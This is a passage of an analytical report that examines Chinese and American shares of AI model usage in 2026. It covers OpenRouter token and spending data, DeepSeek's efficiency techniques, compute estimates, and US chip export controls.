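| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Top Chinese models | Top American models | Unassigned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–28 June | 46.7 trillion | 44% | 9% | 47% | 宋 |
| 7–13 September | 127 trillion | 48% | 17% | 35% | Yicai Global |
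| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 50% | 11% | 39% | Chu |
| 2–8 November | 210 trillion | 55% | 7% | 38% | DoNews |
| 30 November–6 December | 235 trillion | 58% | 9% | 33% | 央广网 |

### The lead with all models counted

The Chinese and American columns are both minimums, but the American one understates actual usage by much more, because usage of American models is spread more widely, while usage of Chinese models is concentrated in a few very popular ones.

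The June figures show how large the error can be. The American models in the top nine had 9% of tokens in the last full week of that month. In the same article, 宋 cites the research firm Exponential View, which calculated from OpenRouter data that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 33% in June, down from 72% a year earlier. The top-nine count missed almost three-quarters of the American share. If American models had at least 33%, Chinese models had at most 67%, a lead of at most about 2 to 1, compared with 4.8 to 1 in the press count for the last full week of June.

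A similar estimate for the week of 23–29 November puts the Chinese lead between about 2 to 1 and 3.5 to 1, compared with the 9 to 1 reported in the press. Chinese models in the top ten had 66% of the tokens, which sets the minimum Chinese share. Open-weight models from all countries had 78%, according to OpenRouter. That is a reasonable upper limit because most major Chinese models are open-weight, though closed Chinese models could push the share slightly higher. Nearly all the remaining tokens went to American models.

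The lower end may be closer to the truth. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven Chinese developers had 87% of open-weight tokens over the last eight weeks of OpenRouter's study. Applying that to the 78% gives 68%, or a lead of just over 2 to 1. The Chinese share may have been somewhat higher that week, because several Chinese models did unusually well.

Journalists could make a much better count with existing data. OpenRouter publishes daily totals for its 50 most-used models and one combined figure for all the others.

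### Why OpenRouter favours Chinese models

Even a complete count of OpenRouter usage would probably overstate the Chinese share of the wider developer market. A company that has settled on GPT or Claude has little need for a marketplace, because it can buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through its usual cloud company. A marketplace is most useful to developers who compare prices and switch often. It also suits open-weight models especially well, since many providers can offer the same model. According to ifanr, 50 inference providers offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 through OpenRouter.

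The direct sales that OpenRouter misses are large. a16z's *State of AI*, a version of the 2025 study on Andreessen Horowitz's website, puts OpenAI's sales to developers at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. OpenRouter was then processing about 1 trillion a day for all developers combined. OpenRouter has grown more than thirtyfold since, so that 8-to-1 ratio is out of date, but OpenAI's direct sales have presumably grown too.

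OpenRouter also misses Chinese companies' direct sales and the models that people run on their own machines. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, argues that OpenRouter's data are therefore misleading about small models, which can run on an ordinary computer. Leaving out locally run models hides some usage of open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, but none of closed American models, which can't be run locally. Overall, OpenRouter's data probably still overstate China's share, but nobody has measured by how much.

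Price strongly affects which models people use. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 costs an average of about $0.02 per million tokens on OpenRouter, according to ifanr, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $0.59, nearly 30 times as much. In November, only two of the ten highest-ranked models on a leading index of model intelligence received more than 1% of OpenRouter's tokens. Developers who process a lot of text often choose a much cheaper model that is good enough.

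A free trial can put a model at the top of the ranking before anyone has decided that it is worth paying for. CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) describes a week in spring when a free version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus led with 4.6 trillion tokens. American companies also offer free models, and a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra supplied about a fifth of the top American models' tokens in early December.

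Price is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek raised its prices significantly in mid-August, as Chu notes, but its usage still grew rapidly in the autumn.

Automated agents have the largest effect on the token count. An agent fixing a bug may call a model a hundred times, sending the same files and instructions each time, and OpenRouter counts them again at every call. In October the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November agents accounted for 79% of the platform's tokens but 21% of its requests.

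The Chinese lead disappears if we count requests instead of tokens. In the week to 6 December, four Chinese developers received 43.9% of requests and four American ones received 46.9%, according to 央广网. DeepSeek was first with 30.6%, followed by OpenAI with 21.4% and Google with 17.6%. Requests are an imperfect measure too, since translating one sentence counts as much as rewriting a program. But the comparison shows that the Chinese lead in tokens comes mainly from longer requests, many of which contain text the model has already processed.

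### Who gets the money on OpenRouter

Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. Most of them are American, so the Chinese share of spending is unlikely to be much above a quarter. In April, Codesota estimated each developer's share of spending by multiplying its tokens by its current average price. The Chinese developers it included accounted for 22% of spending and 52% of tokens, while Anthropic alone accounted for 46% of spending and 12% of tokens.

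DeepSeek's share of tokens has also been larger than its share of spending. In the year to November, it had 46% of open-weight tokens but 31% of spending on open-weight models, 凤凰网科技 reports. In October and November, V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 33% of the tokens for writing code, while Claude Opus 5.5 processed 3.5% but accounted for 27% of the spending.

Chinese companies have nonetheless made large gains among paying customers. According to ifanr, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek together had 34% of spending on AI for programming in November, up from 4% a year earlier. Anthropic's share fell from 76% in January to 39%. Programming is one of the most valuable uses of AI, so these figures are stronger evidence of Chinese progress than the token totals, which one very cheap model can dominate.

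Chinese models have also gained customers inside the United States, although the reported figures vary. Fortune reported that they accounted for 58% of American firms' tokens in mid-July. In August, Global Times, citing the People's Daily, reported that the share had stayed above 30% and peaked at 46%. Because that peak is below Fortune's figure, the two reports probably define American companies or their usage differently.

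### "Global usage" and usage inside China

Many headlines about "global usage" use only OpenRouter data. CGTN reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in "global token usage", and CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, wrote about "global usage rankings". Chu called OpenRouter's total the number of tokens AI models had processed worldwide. All three articles name OpenRouter as the source, but a reader who sees only the headline would assume the figures cover all token usage worldwide.

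China's official count of domestic usage shows how far off that assumption is. The count was 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and, according to TechNode, passed 500 trillion a day in June. That is about 3,500 trillion a week, or about 75 times OpenRouter's supposedly global total of 46.7 trillion a week in late June.

The official count covers all processing by AI models in China, so in principle it includes the apps and cloud services that OpenRouter leaves out. SUFE estimated in April that Chinese models were processing about 1 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, less than 1% of the official count of 140 trillion. Many of OpenRouter's users are abroad, so its share of the official count would be even smaller.

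Domestic usage rose about 3.6-fold between March and June. Agents probably explain much of the increase, since people in the industry told Chinese reporters that agents repeatedly retrieve information and reread earlier text. But a national total that combines figures from many companies can also rise when more companies report or when companies count more of their internal usage, so some of the increase may not be new demand.

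China's 500 trillion tokens a day can't be converted into a share of world usage, because no equally broad count exists for other countries. Dividing it by OpenAI's 8.6 trillion would be badly misleading, because OpenAI's figure is eight months older and covers only sales to developers, which excludes ChatGPT, while the Chinese figure covers a whole country's apps and businesses. The official count is good evidence that Chinese people and companies use AI on a huge scale, but it doesn't show whether they use it more than Americans do.

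### Consumers, downloads and revenue

Consumer apps are at least as hard to compare. Some companies publish weekly users and others monthly users, and adding up their figures counts people who use several apps more than once. OpenAI also doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so much of Chinese models' share of consumers would reflect the size of China's population and be weak evidence of which models people prefer when they can choose freely.

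Downloads are a natural but weak measure of how much open-weight models are used. Most developers get these models from Hugging Face, an American website where anyone can download them. But even a complete count of downloads would be a poor guide to usage, because an inference provider may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, and an automated test may download the same model every night without using it for real work. In August, Global Times found that four of the five models on Hugging Face's trending list had links to Chinese companies, but that list measures recent attention and can change within days.

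Another possible measure is derivatives, the new models that developers make by modifying existing ones. These show which models other developers build on, but it is often unclear which country a derivative belongs to. Codesota counts TNG Tech among its Chinese labs, although TNG is a German company that has built models from DeepSeek's. TNG's models processed 1.13 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, more than Moonshot AI's. An analyst could classify them by who made the original model or by who made the final version.

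China's share looks smallest when measured by revenue. Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, or about 9% of the eight companies' combined AI revenue. The comparison leaves out Google and many others, so 9% isn't the six firms' share of the world market.

Revenue also understates the usage of cheaper models. Global Times cites a UBS estimate that Chinese models typically cost 10 to 20% as much to use as foreign ones. At those prices, Chinese firms earning a tenth as much as foreign firms would be selling 50 to 100% as many tokens. This calculation is very rough, since much of the revenue comes from subscriptions and many Chinese apps are free. Still, it suggests the Chinese firms' share of usage is well above their 9% of revenue. Revenue also leaves out most of the value of open-weight models run by other companies,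 which may pay the maker little or nothing.

The table shows Chinese models' share of AI usage by each measure. The OpenRouter rows have a reliable total for usage on that platform, but not for usage worldwide.

| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Is there a sound world total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens, counting only Chinese models in the top ten | 30 November–6 December 2026 | 58%, a minimum | No, one platform |
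| OpenRouter tokens, estimate for all models | 23–29 November 2026 | 66% to about 78% | No, one platform |
| OpenRouter requests, four Chinese developers | 30 November–6 December 2026 | 44% | No, one platform |
| OpenRouter spending, all uses | November 2026 | Roughly a quarter | No, one platform |
| OpenRouter spending on programming, three Chinese developers | November 2026 | 34% | No, one platform |
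| Tokens processed inside China | June 2026 | Unknown; over 500 trillion a day | No |
| Direct sales to developers | 2026 | Unknown | No |
| Consumer users | 2026 | Unknown | No |
| Downloads and derivatives of open-weight models | 2026 | Unknown | No |
| AI revenue of six Chinese firms, OpenAI and Anthropic | 2026 | About 9% | No, eight companies |

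## How can so small a share of compute go with so large a share of usage?

The Chinese models that lead OpenRouter's ranking need very little compute per token. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 processed about 100 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, and a few thousand H100s could probably have handled them all. That is well under 1% of the AI compute in China.

Two other factors help explain the gap between China's shares of compute and usage. Some usage of Chinese models runs on American chips abroad, and most of the world's AI chips are probably used for something other than answering customers' requests to language models.

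### Where Chinese models run

Because many Chinese labs publish their weights, companies abroad can serve the models without using any chips in China. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers overseas. US companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than half of the cloud market. Inference providers rent capacity in American data centres and use it to serve Chinese models to customers around the world. Bresnick and his co-authors argue that American investment in data centres therefore helps America's Chinese competitors.

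Nvidia benefits from selling chips regardless of which models run on them, and it helps companies deploy Chinese models. In May 2026, for example, it published a version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash in Nvidia's 4-bit number format (Nvidia, 2026).

Most of the customers are abroad too. In OpenRouter's 2025 study, accounts billed in China used 6% of tokens, compared with 47% for the United States, 21% for Europe and 9% for Singapore. Chinese models' share of American companies' OpenRouter tokens has since risen from less than 10% in early 2025, briefly reaching 63% in July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

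*China AI System #4*, a newsletter essay by leonliao, infers from the billing data that most foreign usage of Chinese models probably runs on American clouds. Large companies find it easier to approve a model that comes through their existing Amazon or Microsoft account than a direct connection to a Chinese supplier. When Amazon added DeepSeek's R1, it ran the model in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon.

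The data don't establish that inference, because a customer billed in the United States can send requests to DeepSeek's own servers as easily as to Amazon's.

No public source divides OpenRouter's Chinese-model traffic between hosts in China and hosts abroad. Partial evidence suggests that DeepSeek itself handles much of the traffic to its most popular model. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026), the model's page on the platform, listed DeepSeek as the only host around the time of the model's release on 17 October. The model topped the ranking in its first full week. Bresnick and his co-authors count at least 16 providers based outside China that now offer it, but the average price customers pay, about $0.02 per million tokens, is still roughly what DeepSeek's own price list would produce. Other hosts may have matched DeepSeek's prices, so the average price doesn't prove that DeepSeek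 still handles much of the traffic.

Amazon offers DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't seem to serve many tokens from Chinese models through OpenRouter. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for running AI models, handled 252 billion OpenRouter tokens on 26 August and billed $1.5 million for them, or about $6 per million tokens. The equivalent figure for the Claude Platform on AWS, which sells Anthropic's models, is $6.70. DeepSeek's models cost a tiny fraction of that, so most of Bedrock's OpenRouter traffic was probably Claude.

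Foreign hosting probably matters more outside OpenRouter, when companies use Chinese models through their own cloud accounts or run them on their own chips. Customers have plenty of alternatives to Chinese servers, but the number of foreign hosts doesn't measure how many tokens they process.

### How a token becomes cheap

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4.1 Flash model, gives a detailed example of how labs reduce the cost of a token. Most of the savings come from four techniques.

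The first is the mixture-of-experts design. In a traditional language model, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of each layer into many small blocks, called experts, and chooses a few of them for each token. In each layer, V4.1 Flash chooses six of 384 experts and adds one that it always uses. It uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion main parameters when it writes a token.

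The model activates only 8 billion parameters to read a token. It has 40 layers, but most input tokens go through only the first 20, and the other 20 use the output of those layers. This nearly halves the compute needed for reading, which suits agents because they read far more than they write.

A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic but not memory. The next token might need any of the experts, so the host has to keep all 552 billion parameters loaded. At one byte each, they would fill seven H100s. The design favours hosts with a lot of traffic, because thousands of users can share one copy of the model.

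The second technique changes attention, the process by which the model uses earlier text. The chip keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a store called the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In the standard design, the model reads the whole cache each time it generates a token, so long texts take a lot of memory and arithmetic.

With sparse attention, the model quickly scores the stored entries and then reads only the most relevant ones (512 in V4.1 Flash). Lengthening the text from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic for each output token by only a quarter.

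Compressed attention shrinks the cache by merging neighbouring tokens into one entry and letting several layers share the same entries. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the previous generation, for a million-token text that generation's cache was already about 2% of the size of a common design's cache. V4.1 Flash needs 890 bytes of cache per token, about a quarter as much as V4 Flash.

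The average agent request on OpenRouter contains 86,200 tokens, which take up 77 megabytes of cache in V4.1 Flash. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold about 1,000 such requests, ignoring the space for parameters. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much cache per token, so the same request would have taken about 34 gigabytes and the chip could have held two.

The third technique, low-precision arithmetic, uses fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits halves the memory needed and can double the speed on chips that support the format. V4.1 Flash stores most of the numbers in its cache in 4 bits each, but converts them to a more precise format before using them in attention. This saves memory but not arithmetic. It also allows the method to work on chips that can't calculate in that 4-bit format, which is useful for a lab whose model has to run on many kinds of hardware.

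The last technique, caching between requests, saves the most compute on agents' requests, because agents resend so much of the same text. If the host has kept the KV cache from the previous request, it can load the cache and process only the new text. DeepSeek keeps the cache on disk for at least 72 hours.

According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), just under 90% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter were cached input in September, up from about 60% in January, and about 1% were output. In people's requests, most tokens are fresh input and about 12% are output.

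Companies outside China also cache heavily. The median host on OpenRouter took 85% of agents' input from cache in September, up from 44% in January, and OpenAI was above 90%. But DeepSeek had the highest rate, at around 96%.

### What customers pay

The table compares DeepSeek's prices for V4.1 Flash with Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 5, in dollars per million tokens. The last row uses OpenRouter's example of an agent's token mix, which is 87% cached input, 12% fresh input and 1% output.

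| | V4.1 Flash, off-peak | V4.1 Flash, peak | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.003 | $0.006 | $0.20 |
| Fresh input | $0.15 | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| Output | $0.60 | $1.20 | $10.00 |
| Typical mix for an agent | $0.027 | $0.053 | $0.51 |

For an agent, Claude Sonnet 5 costs about 10 to 19 times as much per token. This doesn't mean it uses 10 to 19 times as much compute, because prices also have to cover research and profit, and Anthropic can charge more if customers think its model is better.

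Headline comparisons often use only output prices, which makes the price gap look larger. The consultancy Sinolytics, for example, compared $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 with $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a ratio of 89 to 1. In the example above, output makes up only about a fifth of the bill for either model.

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper task either. V4.1 Flash's output price in yuan was 11% below its predecessor's at launch. However, the research firm Artificial Analysis found in tests that it wrote about 89,000 tokens per task, compared with 62,000 for the earlier model (宋, 2026, *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑*). At those prices, the output for an average task cost about 28% more. Using more tokens for the same work also helps a model in rankings by token count.

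Much of OpenRouter's growth has been in the cheapest kinds of token. Between early January and late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold but spending grew only 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84%. 凤凰网科技 reports that caching accounted for 33% of that fall, customers switching to cheaper open-weight models for 28%, and the rising share of input tokens for 16%. In January, tokens used by agents cost more than tokens used by people, but by November they cost $0.12 per million, compared with $0.41 for people. Compute has therefore probably grown much less than the token count.

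### How many chips one model needs

For each token, a model does roughly two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. An H100's peak speed is about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. These two figures let us estimate how many chips a model's traffic requires.

Chu reported that V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in the week of 5–11 October, or about 68 million a second. Suppose that each token used 20 billion active parameters, about the same as the 21 billion in Tencent's Hy3. Each token would then take 40 billion operations:

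68 million × 40 billion ÷ 2,000 trillion ≈ 1,400 H100s

Chips rarely run near their peak speed. At 10% of peak, the model would need 14,000 H100s, or about 0.07% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents in the world at the end of 2025.

The published parameter counts lower the compute estimate. If 99% of tokens are input, as they are for agents, the average token uses about 8.1 billion active parameters instead of 20 billion. If 90% of the tokens are also cached, the model only has to process the other 10%.

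The table shows the number of H100s at 10% of peak speed. It also covers the week of 23–29 November, for which 金融界's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017周调用量100万亿Token，连续六周居首* (2026) put the newer version of the model at 100 trillion tokens.

| Assumption | 41 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion active parameters, nothing cached | 14,000 | 33,000 |
| Published parameter counts, nothing cached | 5,500 | 13,000 |
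| Published parameter counts, 90% cached | 600 | 1,500 |

The 10% is a guess, but a rough calculation of the memory limits supports it. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total and can read about 27 terabytes a second. The model's main parameters take up 552 gigabytes at one byte each, which leaves 88 gigabytes for the KV caches of about 1,100 average agent requests. To write one more token for every request, the chips must read up to 640 gigabytes, which they can do about 42 times a second. At that rate, they write about 46,000 tokens a second and use about 9% of their peak arithmetic speed.

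A real service would generate fewer tokens than that, because it needs memory for other things and may handle fewer requests at once to give each user a faster reply. DeepSeek recovers some of the loss with a small helper model that drafts five tokens at a time for the main model to check.

If the chips reach only a fifth of their theoretical rate, writing the November output, about 1.7 million tokens a second, would take about 1,400 H100s. A quarter of the theoretical rate is more realistic for input, because the model can process many input tokens in one pass. At that rate, reading the fresh input would take about 500 more, for a total of about 1,900. In its launch notice, DeepSeek (2026) invites anyone planning "a large-scale deployment" with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch, which hints that this is the right scale.

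Cached tokens need storage and data transfer instead of arithmetic. If every request in that November week had been an average agent request, the hosts would have had to load about 150 gigabytes of cache a second. Keeping all new entries for 72 hours would take about 4 petabytes (4,000 terabytes) of disk space. A large data centre can handle both without difficulty.

Prices provide a separate check. At $0.02 per million tokens, customers paid about $2 million for the 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it had about 1 million H100e on average. That is roughly $290 per H100e each week, so $2 million would rent about 7,000 H100e for a week. Unless the hosts are selling at a loss or have much cheaper chips, they can't be using many more than that.

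A fleet of 1,900 to 7,000 H100s would be at most 0.2% of the 3.7 million H100e that China may have at the end of 2026. The hosts also need spare chips for busy hours, when DeepSeek doubles its prices to balance demand, but even three times as many chips would be less than 0.6% of China's total. V4.1 Flash could therefore lead OpenRouter's ranking even if all its tokens were processed in China.

The conclusion holds even when the other Chinese models are included. Suppose that Chinese models processed 200 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a week, slightly more than the upper estimate for late November, that they all had 42 billion active parameters, like Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, and that the hosts cached nothing. Even under these deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the hosts would need about 140,000 H100s running at 10% of peak speed, which is only about 4% of China's compute and 0.3% of the world's.

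OpenRouter accounts for only part of the load on DeepSeek's models, however. OpenCode, a coding tool, processed 8 trillion V4 Flash tokens on 1 August alone, according to 华尔街见闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*. OpenRouter handled 7.2 trillion of them in the entire week. Five trillion of OpenCode's tokens came from free trials, so that day was probably unusual, but the total number of chips serving DeepSeek's models must be several times the OpenRouter estimate.

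### What the rest of the compute does

A country's share of tokens would be a poor guide to its share of compute even if every token took the same amount of compute, because many AI chips never run language models for customers.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e for research, training and inference combined, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, these five American labs used about 6.1 million. The ranges are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, at 1.0 to 2.5 million.

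Companies had bought about 20 million H100e worldwide by then, but perhaps only 16 million were in use, because installation takes time. The five labs therefore used roughly 38% of the working compute. The exact share is uncertain, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably less than half.

Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that pay for Gemini. Much of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems. According to outside estimates, Meta split its AI compute in mid-2025 about equally between frontier AI and choosing posts and advertisements. Smaller labs train their own models, inference providers run open-weight ones, and other companies use AI chips for video, biology or robotics.

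The leading labs use only part of their compute to serve customers. The best evidence available is from OpenAI, which in 2025 used half its compute for inference and half for research and training. If the other four labs divided theirs in the same way, all five would have used about 3 million H100e for inference, or 15 to 19% of the world's total. This estimate extrapolates from one company and leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to sell the labs' models to their own customers, which might add about 25% to OpenAI's total compute.

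The half of OpenAI's compute used for inference, about 870,000 H100 equivalents, could process about 6,500 trillion tokens a week with V4.1 Flash, even at 10% of peak speed and without caching. That is about 26 times OpenRouter's weekly total for all models. OpenAI actually uses those chips to serve its own models to about a billion people, and almost none of that usage appears on OpenRouter.

Epoch AI's estimates don't cover Chinese labs, so there is no comparable figure for how DeepSeek or Alibaba divides its chips. But if serving popular models takes so little of China's compute, a chip shortage is more likely to limit Chinese labs' research and training than their position in OpenRouter's ranking.

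### Can China's chips process 500 trillion tokens a day?

China's official count of domestic usage is a much harder test than OpenRouter. It passed 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, or about 5.8 billion a second. With 20 billion active parameters and nothing cached, the same calculation gives:

5.8 billion × 40 billion ÷ 2,000 trillion ≈ 116,000 H100s

At 10% of peak speed, that becomes about 1.2 million H100e. China probably had around 2.6 million in June, and its stock is on course to double over the year. The usage in the official count would therefore have taken up about 44% of the country's AI compute. That seems high, because the same chips also have to train models and recommend videos.

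Caching makes the figure much easier to believe. If half of the tokens were cached, the load would fall to about 22% of China's compute. If 90% were cached, as is typical for agents on OpenRouter, it would fall to 4 or 5%. Nobody has published the caching rate for China as a whole. It was probably between 50% and 90%, since agents had caused much of the growth but hundreds of millions of people were also using chatbots.

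Memory speed doesn't rule out the token count either. If 6% of the tokens were output, about halfway between the output shares for agents and for people, Chinese chips would have had to generate about 350 million tokens a second. China imported roughly 1.5 million H20s, whose fast memory suits them to generating output. If each generated 1,000 tokens a second, about a sixth of the theoretical rate for V4.1 Flash on an H100, fewer than a quarter of the H20s could have produced all the output.

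The official count would be doubtful under less favourable assumptions. If the models had 42 billion active parameters and no input was cached, processing that many tokens would have taken about nine-tenths of China's compute. Huawei's chips may also run slower than their rated speeds, which would leave less capacity than the H100e total suggests. Still, 500 trillion tokens a day is plausible with China's chips if its companies mostly use efficient models and cache much of the input.

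The growth rate is harder to sustain than the level. The official count rose 3.6-fold between March and June. At that pace, it would reach about 6,400 trillion tokens a day in December. Processing that many with nothing cached would take about 15 million H100s, four times China's projected stock. Caching 90% of the tokens would reduce this to 1.5 million, or about 40% of the stock. China could therefore sustain that growth only if its chips had already processed nearly all the additional tokens.

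## What do US chip export controls block, and how many AI chips can China make?

US export controls keep most of the best AI chips out of China, along with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the machines needed to make comparable chips. China's chipmakers will probably produce about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026, or roughly 3% of the AI compute the world adds that year. The shortage of HBM limits them more than anything else.

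Beijing restricts the supply too. It has held back Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let Chinese companies buy.

### How the chip controls developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it both had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS calculates the score by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.

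The H100 was well over both thresholds, with a score of about 15,800 (1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8). But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both, so Nvidia could slow the H100's connections to other chips, keep its arithmetic speed the same, and sell the modified chip in China as the H800.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which ended sales of the H800. It also added lower thresholds that take the chip's area into account, so companies couldn't get around the rule by using many small chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368, just under one of the new thresholds, 2,400. The rule set no limit on memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

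| Chip | Performance score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

Chips designed to stay within the export-control thresholds sold well in China. Epoch AI cites estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B.

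In April 2025, the US government added memory to its controls by requiring an export licence for Nvidia's H20 and any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The government promised licences in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in late July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

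By then Beijing was the obstacle to sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In May 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, the news site Forkast reports.

### How many H200s have reached China?

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's performance score is nearly seven times the H20's, so this was a much larger concession than the H20 licences. BIS began reviewing applications individually in January 2026.

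The US government collects its 25% as an import tariff. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring them into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS has approved far more chips than China has received. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to US government records that EconoTimes (2026) described. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped". Washington approved ten companies, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, which is consistent with the total. Most of each allowance has to stay outside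 the mainland, according to James.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each in the summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

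By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and intermediaries had brought in small numbers more, according to Reuters' unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If "several" means three to six, the mainland has received roughly 30,000 to 60,000 H200s, which would be 1 or 2% of the compute China may have at the end of 2026.

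The report that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong comes from the same article, and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the chip family that includes the H200) to China in the quarter to 25 October. Each H200 probably costs about $30,000, so those sales would cover only about 80,000 chips. If Kessler was right in July, earlier sales can't account for the rest. Either most of the stockpile came through other channels, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

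On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The licences may still be valid, but they have little effect while Nvidia isn't shipping and Beijing isn't approving large imports. In July, Chinese officials were reportedly planning to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training only, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

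Chinese companies want more than that. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

Chinese companies have also gone back to buying chips that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. A chip that stays under the original performance-score limit of 4,800 is equivalent to at most 0.3 of an Nvidia H100, so 3 million would add at most 0.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Even half of that would be a large addition to China's supply, if Nvidia delivers the cards and Beijing lets them in.

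### Chinese-owned buyers abroad

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. The article suggests that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without licences. Trump administration officials dispute that there was a gap.

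BIS presented this step as a clarification rather than a new restriction. The October 2023 rule supports that description, because it already had a headquarters test. But BIS issued another rule in November 2026 that restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This implies that the written rules had not stayed intact.

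The November rule restricts remote access. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

### Controls on machines and memory

A second set of controls makes it difficult for China to replace lost imports by producing equivalent chips in large numbers at its own factories.

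The most important machines are for lithography, the process of printing a circuit onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted other tools for making advanced processors and memory, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023.

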